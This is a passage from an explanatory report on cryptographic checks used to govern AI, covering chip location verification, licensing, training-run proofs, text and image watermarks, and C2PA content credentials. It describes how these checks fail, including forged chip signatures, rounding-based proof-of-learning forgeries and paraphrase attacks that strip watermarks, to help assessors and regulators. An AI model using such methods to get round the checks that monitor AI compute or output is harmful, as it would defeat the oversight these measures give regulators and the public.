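The response time only limits how far away the signing device can be, and that device might not be the chip. A smuggler who copied the chip's private key could put it on an ordinary computer in Johor, which would answer within a millisecond or two while the chip trained models in Shenzhen. Without the key, a computer in Johor would have to forward each random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, adding at least 17 milliseconds.

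A smuggler has physical access to the chip, so physical attacks like TEE.fail are a serious threat. An attacker who can break the signature algorithm does not need to open the chip.

The damage from a break depends on how the regulator recognises a genuine chip. If it accepts any key that carries the manufacturer's certificate, a forger who breaks the manufacturer's key can fake any number of chips. IAPS suggests combining location checks with a central chip registry. If the registry lists every chip's public key, a false certificate is useless and the forger must break each chip's key separately. A quantum computer that needed 264 days per key would then take over 7,000 years to break the keys for a shipment of 10,000 chips, while one that needed 20 minutes per key would take under five months.

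Symmetric keys would avoid the public-key problem. The manufacturer could put a different random secret in each chip and keep a copy, and the chip would answer each random number with a keyed hash. Neither a quantum computer nor an attack on elliptic curves would break this scheme. But anyone with the list of secrets could fake a reply from any chip. That may be acceptable for export controls, where the regulator trusts the manufacturer, but two rival states would struggle to agree on who should hold the list.

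### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for advanced chips exported from the United States. As of 5 December 2026, it was close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on 26 March that it had approved the bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), by a vote of 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). In July, members of Congress moved to put it and two other export-control measures into the annual defence bill, which Beijing condemned as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

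The chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval needed and that negotiators expected to release the text within days. Another of the three measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months.

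The Chip Security Act may not lead to location checks by timed reply. An August 2025 version filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) required a mechanism that "permits location verification". The version the committee passed in March, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Periodic audits at the customer's site could satisfy this version, and the Commerce Department would choose the method. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill doesn't require surprise audits, so an owner could move chips before one.

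Commerce would have up to a year to require the first mechanisms, so the deadline would be December 2027 if the bill passes this month. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. The provisions Rehman quotes don't specify a signature algorithm, so Commerce could still require one that resists quantum computers.

The bill would also direct Commerce to require reports when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering. This would help detect clumsy evasion, but a forged signature would produce neither a failure nor any sign of tampering, so nobody would file a report.

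Supporters of the bill and a chip industry group disagree about whether location checks are practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman and former particle physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). The evidence suggests that the check can be built, as Foster says, but running it in Alphabet's own data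 centres is easier than running it on chips whose owners want to cheat.

Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 for customers who want to monitor their chips across several sites. On 30 November 2026, it told specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States that they must use the software to prove where their chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Nvidia has confirmed that the software could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. An assessor should ask whether the chip itself signs the evidence and whether someone outside the customer's network times the reply. If the customer's own computers only report a location, the system is closer to inventory software, which the CSET researchers judged not secure enough.

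Even a perfect location check does not show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China.

### Licences that a chip must renew

Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported, before the bill existed, that Foster wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting. The 2025 bill left this out and, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Foster now plans separate legislation for the new year that would require licences to operate advanced chips.

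*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes how a regulator could license the use of individual AI chips. The regulator signs a licence that allows one named chip a certain amount of use. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its firmware, counts down the allowance as it works, and stops or slows when the licence runs out. The chip needs no network connection, since its owner can deliver the licence by hand. Petrie argues that a firmware update could add this to existing chips that verify their firmware, block a return to older versions and have secure permanent memory. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 meets these requirements. Petrie acknowledges that physical attacks could defeat the design.

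Licences concentrate cryptographic risk much more than location checks do. Each chip signs its own location replies, whereas one regulator's key may sign the licences for every chip in the world. An attacker would need to break only that key to license them all, so even a slow quantum computer would be enough.

However, this signature is unusually easy to make safe. A regulator signs a limited number of licences on its own equipment, which suits LMS, the hash-based scheme that AMD is adopting for firmware, and the chip only has to check the signatures. A manufacturer adding licensing to chips now has little reason to use an elliptic curve.

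### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A licence can limit how much a chip computes but not what it computes. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose attaching a second processor to each AI chip to monitor the chip's data and instructions. They call these devices FlexHEGs. The second processor could sign statements about the work or block work that breaks an agreed rule, such as a training run above a certain size. A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both processors, and anyone could inspect the whole design.

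The enclosure is meant to stop the physical attacks that defeated ordinary enclaves. The rules are "flexible" because their owners could update them as AI or the terms of a treaty changed, so the second processor must be able to verify that an update is genuine. Someone who could forge an update could replace the limit on training with a rule that allowed everything, and the hardware would enforce it. A treaty could require several governments to sign each update, preferably with different algorithms.

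FlexHEG is a proposal for future chips, so a state that agreed to it would still have a large stock of chips without the device and would have to declare, modify or retire them.

### Records that an inspector can rerun

Proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), is a way to check a training run without special hardware. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the settings and the order of the training data. An inspector picks some intervals, starts from the saved weights, repeats the training steps and checks whether the result is close to the next saved copy.

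When an inspector reruns part of the training, the result rarely matches the record exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. The inspector must therefore allow some error, which cheats can exploit. Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, constructed false records that passed the check and took less computation than honest training. Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found forgeries that took even less computation.

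Removing the rounding differences would close that gap. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) reproduced the training of small models exactly across three types of Nvidia chip. The inspector can then compare hashes without allowing for error. Their largest language model had 117 million parameters (individual weights), while some open models now have about a trillion.

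A genuine record of one training run also doesn't rule out a second, secret run. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would choose chips at random and ask the developer to match each fingerprint to a declared run. This would check how the chips were used as well as how the model was trained, but only if the inspectors know about the chips and the owner can't alter the log.

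### Zero-knowledge proofs of AI computation

Rerunning a computation to check it exposes the weights and training data to the inspector. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that the computation was done correctly without revealing either. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties the developer to specific weights while hiding them. A program then turns the calculation into a set of equations and produces a proof that they all hold for those weights. The inspector doesn't have to allow for small numerical differences, and checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the calculation.

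Producing the proof is expensive. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) generates a proof of a pass through a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, and the proof is smaller than 200 kilobytes. A modern AI chip can run the pass in under a second, so the proof takes on the order of a thousand times as long. At an illustrative chip price of $2 an hour, the proof costs about 50 cents. That is affordable for spot checks but not for every answer a popular service gives.

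Proofs of training are further behind. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, needed 15 minutes to prove one training step of a 10-million-parameter image model on 16 images. The finished proof was 1.6 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of training steps.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the few large models with published training figures, took about 31 million chip-hours to train, which comes to $62 million at the same price. The comparison below assumes that proving a training step costs a thousand times as much as performing it, which is a low estimate.

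| Method | Cost of checking 1% of the run | Cost of checking all of it | What the inspector sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning from saved weights | $620,000 | $62 million | Weights and data |
| Zero-knowledge proof | $620 million | $62 billion | Neither |

The published figures are a couple of years old, and faster proof systems will narrow the gap. For now, an inspector checking a large training run would do better to rerun parts of it inside a guarded building that allows the results out but not the weights.

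### Proofs that rest on curves and proofs that rest on hashes

Two proofs of the same statement can depend on different assumptions. One large family of proof systems uses elliptic-curve pairings, which let a verifier check a multiplication of hidden numbers, and its proofs can be as small as a few hundred bytes. Many of these systems need a one-time setup that generates a secret, and anyone who keeps a copy of that secret can prove false statements. *zkLLM* uses a pairing-friendly curve, BLS12-381, for its commitments, but they depend on the discrete logarithm problem being hard, not on pairings.

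Proofs in the other family, often called STARKs, need only a hash function. The prover puts every step of the calculation into a Merkle tree, and random checks of a few places catch a false calculation with overwhelming probability. These proofs need no secret setup and are usually tens or hundreds of kilobytes. The extra size is trivial for a regulator, so hash-based proofs are the better choice for anything that must last.

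The hash function still needs checking, because some systems use the younger Poseidon instead of SHA-256.

If somebody breaks the elliptic curve behind a pairing-based proof, the proof is no longer evidence, because they could forge one for any claim. The break doesn't necessarily expose the developer's secrets. In Groth16, a widely used pairing-based system, the proof hides the weights even from someone with unlimited computing power, so old proofs pose less risk to the developer than to the regulator who relied on them.

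### Why there is so little room for error

Most safety measures use cryptography that the system's owner wants to hold, but a chip's owner may want it to fail, and has the chip, the time and often the money to attack it. The owner may also be a state with its own codebreakers. Such a state could be among the first to have a large quantum computer or a new attack on elliptic curves, and would have strong reasons to keep either secret.

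The inspector would get no warning, because a forged reply is identical to a genuine one. A company whose login keys are broken may at least notice strange activity on its network. Chips also stay in use for years, and if the key or the algorithm is fixed in the hardware, the manufacturer can't repair a chip it has already sold.

A treaty partner could lose confidence in signed statements from chips without any evidence of forgery. The US government knows which algorithms the discoveries of December 2026 affect, but other governments may not. China would have good reason to wonder whether American agencies could forge the signatures that a treaty relied on. Any agreement that relied on such signatures would first require publishing the details of the discoveries or choosing algorithms they do not affect.

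The risk is smaller in everyday export enforcement. A reseller smuggling a few hundred chips is unlikely to have a secret attack on P-256, and could more easily extract a key physically or bribe someone in the supply chain. The cryptographic threat grows if the reseller's customer is a government that can help with such an attack.

### Checks that need no secret key

Inspectors can visit a data centre and count the chips. If 1% of a very large stock is missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one chip that the owner can't produce. If only 0.1% is missing, the sample must be about 3,000 for the same chance. The owner mustn't know in advance which chips the inspectors will ask for. The inspectors also need their own list of chips from the manufacturer, with serial numbers that are hard to move from one chip to another.

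The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found none in which physical inspections detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. They recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious cases. That ranking makes sense as long as the signatures cannot be forged. If they can, timed replies will not catch the most capable cheats, so a regulator should keep enough inspectors to run a smaller programme on inspections alone.

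Other checks concern what the chips are doing. A large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, so a treaty could require the owner to divide them into groups with only slow connections between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and seal the cabinets. Electricity use is hard to hide, since 100,000 chips at 700 watts each draw 70 megawatts before cooling. A power meter can show that a supposedly idle site is busy, but it can't distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work.

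*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines such methods in six largely independent approaches. These draw on the chips' own security features, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. Many of the technologies still have to be built or properly tested. Seals and meters can also be tampered with, but a cheater has to do it site by site, where an inspector may find the damage, and can't defeat them all at once with a mathematical discovery.

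### The four break cases

| Check | Large quantum computer | 256-bit curve attack | Lattice break | Weaker symmetric ciphers or hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location reply signed on P-256 | Fails | Fails | Holds | Weakens |
| Location reply signed on P-384 | Fails | Holds | Holds | Weakens |
| Location reply signed with ML-DSA | Holds | Holds | Fails | Weakens |
| Location reply using a shared symmetric key | Holds | Holds | Holds | Weakens |
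| Chip licence signed with LMS | Holds | Holds | Holds | Weakens |
| Saved training records with hashes | Hold | Hold | Hold | Weaken |
| Pairing-based proof | Fails | Probably fails | Holds | Weakens |
| Hash-based proof | Holds | Holds | Holds | Weakens |
| Inspections, power meters and network seals | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |

An attack on 256-bit curves is the most pressing case, because it could affect chips already in use. "Probably" appears in the table because most pairing systems use groups of about 256 bits, but an attack might depend on a feature of one particular curve. The regulator would have to stop accepting replies signed on the affected curve and send inspectors until the manufacturer could supply new keys for another algorithm. If the hardware didn't allow that, inspections would have to continue for as long as the chips were in use.

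A break in lattice cryptography would do little damage today, but it would matter a great deal if Commerce made the lattice-based signature scheme ML-DSA the only option and manufacturers built it permanently into hardware. If chips could respond with either a signature or a keyed hash, the regulator could use the hash when signatures were no longer secure. Weakened hash functions would endanger saved training records just as they would evaluation transcripts, but if an inspector held copies of the saved weights, the training could still be rerun.

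## Watermarks and content credentials

A watermark is a statistical signal hidden in AI-generated content, such as a pattern in the choice of words or in the pixels of a picture. A content credential is a signed record, attached to a file, of who or what made it. A screenshot of a picture loses the credential but usually keeps the watermark. Anyone can check the exact claim in a credential, but detecting a watermark usually requires a secret key and gives only a probability.

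### How a text watermark works

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Often several tokens would work equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice, but a watermark makes the choice depend on a secret key.

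John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published one of the simplest designs in 2023:

1. The software feeds the secret key and the preceding token into a keyed function, such as a keyed hash.
2. The result divides the model's vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half. The division looks random and changes at every step.
3. The software slightly raises the probability of the favoured tokens, and the model chooses as usual.
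4. A detector with the same key works out the division at each position and counts the favoured tokens. It doesn't need the model.

A writer who doesn't know the key will use favoured tokens about half the time, or 100 times in a text of 200 tokens. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07. If the detector finds 140 favoured tokens, the score is

*z* = (140 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 5.7

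An unmarked text would score this high about once in a hundred million times.

Suppose an editor then replaces half of the tokens. About 70 of the 100 remaining tokens and about 50 of the 100 new ones are favoured, so *z* drops to 2.8. (It would drop further in practice, because each new token also changes the division for the token after it.) About one unmarked text in 350 scores this high, so a university that accused students on that evidence would wrongly accuse nearly 30 of every 10,000 who wrote their own essays. Short texts have the same problem, since 35 favoured tokens out of 50 also give a score of 2.8.

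The watermark is also weak where the model has little choice of next token. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one good token, and much computer code is similarly constrained.

### SynthID in Gemini and Claude

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which the company described in *Nature* in 2024, draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them, so a word the model would almost never choose almost never enters the tournament. It scores each candidate using the key and the preceding few tokens, and the higher score wins each match. The detector recalculates the scores and checks whether their average is higher than chance would explain.

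Google tested its SynthID-Text watermark on part of Gemini's live traffic, comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers across nearly 20 million responses. Google reports that the ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and that human raters who compared answers side by side saw none either. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make the answers worse, but the trial did not measure how well the watermark survives attempts to remove it.

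Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text for Claude in August 2026, with its own key. Anthropic's detector cannot recognise text from Gemini, so checking whether any AI wrote a text requires asking each provider separately. Even then, finding no mark would not show that a human wrote it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older Claude models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

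SynthID also watermarks images, using one neural network to make tiny changes to the pixels and another to detect them. This kind of watermark's security depends on training and secrecy rather than on a mathematical problem that an assessor could examine.

### Watermarks with security proofs

In 2023, Christ, Gunn and Zamir designed a text watermark that is provably undetectable without the key. Even someone who can query the model as often as they like cannot tell marked answers from unmarked ones. The watermark therefore cannot visibly reduce quality, because that would make it detectable.

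The model first chooses tokens at random as usual, until the passage is too unpredictable to guess. A keyed function then uses that passage as a starting value to generate the randomness for choosing all later tokens. The detector tries each passage as a possible starting value and checks whether the tokens that follow match the key.

The proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to calculate and infeasible to reverse. Their existence is about the safest assumption in cryptography, because ciphers and digital signatures would be impossible without them. But the design is fragile, because changing a word in the starting passage stops the detector from recognising the text that depends on it.

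Christ and Gunn addressed that weakness in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). A pseudorandom code produces strings of bits that look random, but someone with the key can recognise them even after some of the bits have changed. The watermark uses such a string in place of the model's random choices. Image models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, so the string can set the sign of each noise value. The detector works backwards from the picture to estimate the noise.

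The secret key is essentially a list of small groups of positions in the string. In a marked string, the bits in most groups add up to an even number. About half the groups have even sums in an unmarked string, while noticeably more than half still do in a damaged marked string.

These codes need stronger assumptions than the 2023 design. The first is that "learning parity with noise" (LPN) is hard. LPN resembles the learning-with-errors problem behind ML-KEM, except that every number is a single bit and some of the answers are wrong. The second, called planted XOR, is that nobody can find the secret groups in the table of bits that serves as the public key. Christ and Gunn can drop planted XOR if LPN is hard enough, and *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) cites this stronger LPN assumption as the basis for such codes. *Watermarks for Language Models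 via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) relies on a variant of LPN in which the hidden solution contains very few ones.

Cryptographers have studied LPN for decades, but planted XOR has had much less attention. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis probably doesn't affect either. The stronger LPN assumption only requires the exponent of an attack's running time to grow about as fast as the square root of the problem's size, and the new algorithms for 3-SAT are much slower than that.

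The problem is that real text and pictures limit how large these codes can be. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the first concrete security analysis of the only practical version.

| Target | Result of the attack | Security left |
|---|---|---|
| Image watermark | Detects the mark without the secret key | Below 46 bits |
| Image watermark | Removes the mark | Below 60 bits |
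| Text watermark, up to about 131,000 symbols | Removes the mark | At most 75 bits |

A computer that performs a billion operations per second would finish 2^46 operations in less than a day. Under some settings, detection took only 2^22 operations, which the same computer would finish in a fraction of a second. Better settings and a new way of generating keys would make detection harder. But a text watermark would need more than 16 million symbols to reach 128-bit security against removal, and the longest model output Wang and colleagues considered was about 33,000 tokens.

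In a test on a DeepSeek model, the official detector could not find the text watermark. When the model wrote at a reasonable quality, its word choices were not random enough to carry the code. The image version is still usable, but it lacks the full secrecy that its proof seems to guarantee.

### Whether any watermark can resist removal

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no watermark can stop a determined attacker from removing it without badly damaging the content. Their proof rests on three premises:

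1. *The attacker can judge quality.* Given a prompt and an altered answer, the attacker can tell whether the answer is still good. Another AI model can do this, and judging an answer is usually easier than writing one.
2. *The attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality.* Enough of these changes can lead from one good answer to almost any other.
3. *The detector rarely flags unmarked content.* Otherwise nobody could use it. It follows that most of the possible good answers carry no mark.

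An attacker who keeps making changes and rejects those that reduce quality will end up with something close to a random good answer, which the detector is unlikely to flag. The attacker doesn't need the key or a model as capable as the one that wrote the original. Zhang and colleagues removed three text watermarks and some image watermarks with only a minor loss of quality. They expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, and the strength of today's freely available models supports this.

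One reply is that the second premise sometimes fails. For example, there may be no path of small, harmless changes from one correct program or legal clause to another. But this does little to help watermarking, because text with few good alternatives is also hard to watermark.

Designers can instead offer a weaker guarantee. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) requires detection to work only while a long enough stretch of the text stays close to what the model wrote. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) describes an image watermark whose underlying code tolerates up to a fixed number of changed bits. Neither guarantee contradicts the impossibility result, because both limit how much the attacker may change. If a vendor calls a watermark "provably robust", an assessor should ask for that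 limit and compare it with how much an ordinary paraphrase changes.

Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, but suggests the result is then arguably no longer AI-generated. That makes sense if a person rewrites the text, but not if a second model without a watermark does, because the text is still entirely machine-made.

Watermarks can still catch people who copy an answer without thinking, and they can help a developer keep its own model's output out of later training data. They are a poor defence against an organised propaganda campaign, which can paraphrase its output automatically or use a downloaded model with the watermarking code switched off.

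### Secret keys and access to detectors

Most text watermarks use the same key for marking and detecting. Anyone who obtains that key can check whether an edited text has lost its mark, or put the mark into something a human wrote. A forged watermark could make a journalist's article look as if Claude had written it.

Providers therefore have to let people use the detector without giving them the key. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to some businesses and to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. Providers can protect the key by running the detector on their own servers, since a downloadable detector would have to contain it. But attackers can still test altered texts against a remote detector, so providers should limit and monitor requests.

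Replacing a leaked key may not stop forgeries. The EU's code of practice, discussed below, says that a new detector must still recognise content marked under the old one. If the provider keeps accepting the old key, a forger who has it can produce text that appears to date from before the leak, because the text carries no date. The provider could identify such forgeries by keeping hashes of past answers, but that may worry users who care about privacy.

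*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) avoids the shared key by hiding a digital signature in the text. The model writes an opening passage, and the software hashes and signs it. The model then generates each later block of tokens so that the block's hash gives the next bit of the encoded signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the provider can make a new one.

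This design will be hard to move to post-quantum signatures. An Ed25519 signature has 512 bits, while the smallest ML-DSA signature has 19,360. Even with only one token per block, the text would need more than 19,000 tokens, or roughly 14,500 words. The real design uses several tokens per block and adds error correction, so it would need far more.

Pseudorandom codes can also have a public key, but this key lets anyone add a mark, and only the holder of the secret key can detect one. A regulator could give the same public key to every AI company and check all their output with one detector. A mark would not prove that any of those companies made the content, because anyone with the public key could have added it.

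### How a content credential works

The usual standard for content credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The group had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, but adoption of the standard remains uneven.

When a camera, editing program or AI service that supports the C2PA standard creates a picture, it writes a list of statements, such as when it made the picture and whether it used AI. It adds a cryptographic hash of the picture and signs the whole record, called a manifest, with a private key. Software usually stores the manifest in the picture file. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program can add a new signed manifest that includes the earlier one.

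A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates up to an authority it trusts. Websites and signed PDFs use the same kind of certificates (C2PA, 2025). According to IPTC (2025), a standards body for the news media, the C2PA coalition maintains an official list of trusted authorities and planned to freeze an older, interim list on 1 January 2026 while still accepting that list's existing certificates.

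Like a signature on a model file, a valid credential shows who signed the picture and that it has not changed since, but not that what it depicts is real. A camera can produce a valid signature for a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen showing a fake.

Taking a screenshot, converting the file or saving it again can strip the metadata that holds a picture's credentials, and C2PA accepts that anyone can remove it. C2PA's "durable" credentials address this by adding an invisible watermark or using a fingerprint of the picture's appearance so that software can find the original record online. The copy's exact hash will no longer match the record, so the viewer still has to compare the copy with the original picture.

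Credentials have also failed because of faulty software, even though the signature algorithm worked correctly. The encyclopedia article *Content Credentials* describes a flaw in a Nikon camera that let people combine inauthentic images with authentic photographs and get a valid signature on the result. Nikon revoked the certificates.

### The algorithms behind credentials

docs.rs' *Enum c2pa::SigningAlg*, part of the documentation for C2PA's software, lists the seven signature algorithms that the standard allows. A later version, docs.rs' *c2pa 0.82.1*, has the same seven.

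| Name in C2PA | Signature method | Exposed to a 256-bit curve attack |
|---|---|---|
| ES256 | ECDSA, normally on P-256 | Yes |
| ES384 | ECDSA, normally on P-384 | No |
| ES512 | ECDSA, normally on P-521 | No |
| Ed25519 | EdDSA on Curve25519 | Yes |
| PS256, PS384, PS512 | RSA | No |

The number in a signature algorithm's name refers to the hash function. PS256 and ES256 therefore use the same hash function, but only PS256 uses RSA. An assessor can read the algorithm from any signed file but should also check the certificates higher in the chain.

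A quantum computer would break all seven. C2PA plans to add ML-DSA once common cryptographic software broadly supports a stable version, but gives no date. Size is no obstacle here, because a signature and two certificates using ML-DSA-65 would add about 14 kilobytes of keys and signatures to a photograph of perhaps 3 megabytes.

### What a forged credential could do

Removing a credential leaves a viewer with no information about a picture's origin, whereas forging one gives the viewer false proof of it. Someone who could break ES256 could sign a fake photograph of a missile strike in the name of a news agency, and the viewer's software would show the credential as valid. A forger could also attach a false "made with AI" record to genuine footage of a crime.

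The forger could get the public key from a signed picture, which normally carries the certificate containing the key so that viewers can check the signature. The owner of a slow quantum computer would do better to attack a certificate authority on the trust list.

Once such a break became public, people could also dismiss real evidence as forged. Timestamps could protect older photographs, just as they can protect old model signatures, but new photographs would be unprotected until cameras received new keys and signing software.

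Few forgers currently need to break the cryptography behind content credentials. Most pictures online have no credential, so viewers rarely find its absence suspicious, and a forger can post a fake without one. That will change if newspapers, courts and social networks start to rely on credentials. A state with a secret attack on the cryptography would then have good reason to save it for one important forgery.

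### The legal duty to mark AI content

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". A July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers until 2 December to comply for systems already on the market, and that deadline has also passed. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

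Article 50(4) separately requires organisations that use these systems to label deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest. Outside the EU, China has required visible labels and hidden metadata on synthetic content since September 2025.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how providers can meet the marking duty. Signing is voluntary, but the duty applies either way. According to the Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

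Because no single technique currently meets all four legal requirements, the code generally asks for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on images, audio, video and documents that can hold metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and texts under 200 tokens (about 150 words) are exempt. Responding to critics who feared that watermarks would make AI writing worse, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

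The code's measure on signed metadata doesn't name a signature algorithm. IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that meets its criteria, so in practice providers comply with a new law by using signatures that a quantum computer could forge. A provider that wants to reduce the risk from elliptic curves can already choose ES384 or RSA, if its certificate authority supports them.

The code doesn't require providers to keep the signing key confidential where that is impossible, for example when the AI system runs on a user's own computer. Anyone who extracts such a key can sign whatever they like with it, so a credential from a locally run program deserves less trust than one from a company's servers. Under the code, people can also download a signed copy of a detector's result. If a court or newspaper relies on one, the assessor should check its signature algorithm separately from the one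 on the picture.

### The four break cases

| Tool | Large quantum computer | 256-bit curve attack | Lattice break | Weaker symmetric ciphers or hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark with a secret key | Holds | Holds | Holds | Smaller margin |
| Pseudorandom-code watermark | Probably holds | Holds | Uncertain | Holds |
| Watermark containing an Ed25519 signature | Fails | Fails | Holds | Weakens |
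| Credential using ES256 or Ed25519 | Fails | Fails | Holds | Weakens |
| Credential using ES384, ES512 or RSA | Fails | Holds | Holds | Weakens |
| Credential using ML-DSA (planned) | Holds | Holds | Fails | Weakens |

"Holds" means only that the break would not help an attacker, who could still paraphrase a marked text or strip a credential. The entry for pseudorandom codes under a lattice break is uncertain because LPN is related to the lattice problems, but an attack that exploits the repeating pattern in ML-KEM might not work on LPN.

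A quantum computer or an attack on 256-bit curves would not break ordinary text watermarks, because they depend on secret keys and keyed hashes. Photographers would be much worse off, because a genuine photograph usually has no watermark and relies entirely on its credential. News agencies can prepare by storing their original files, recording them in a hash-linked log, and having outsiders keep the log's root.

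A lattice break would affect C2PA only after it migrates to post-quantum signatures, because all three options it has announced are versions of ML-DSA, which is lattice-based. Adding SLH-DSA would reduce that risk, as it would for signed models.

If hash collisions became practical, a forger could create two pictures with the same hash, have a trusted editing program sign the harmless one, and then move its credential to the other. Text watermarks would be much less exposed, because an attacker without the key can't calculate the keyed hashes to search for collisions.

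## Comparing migration dates with the dates of the threats

Most of the measures described so far would survive a quantum computer or an attack on elliptic curves if their owners replaced the vulnerable algorithms first. Whether the owners have enough time depends on how long the replacement takes, how long the old algorithm must keep working, and when somebody breaks it.

### Mosca's inequality

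The usual test comes from the mathematician Michele Mosca. Let *X* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *Y* the number of years that the migration takes, and *Z* the number of years until somebody can break the present encryption. There is a problem if

*X* + *Y* > *Z*

The owner sends the last message under the old algorithm just before the migration ends, *Y* years from now, and that message must stay secret for another *X* years. Suppose an evaluator needs four years to replace its key exchange, and its test results must stay secret for ten years after they are sent. The old algorithm must resist attack for fourteen years, even though the evaluator will stop using it after four. This is why Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), in NIST's draft plan *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, tell organisations to start now even if a quantum computer that can break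 the old algorithm is ten years away.

Signatures need a different version of the inequality. Moody and colleagues note that a login system is secure as long as its algorithm is secure when somebody logs in. For signatures, *T* is the number of years until the last verifier stops trusting the old key, and there is a problem if *T* > *Z*. Giving the signer a new key doesn't shorten *T* if users' software still accepts the old one.

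For software that updates itself, *T* can be a few months. For a device with a fixed signature algorithm, *T* lasts as long as anyone relies on the device. If a manufacturer keeps selling such devices for *Y* more years and each stays in use for *L* years, then *T* = *Y* + *L*. This is Mosca's sum, with the life of the device replacing the time a secret must be kept.

### The deadlines

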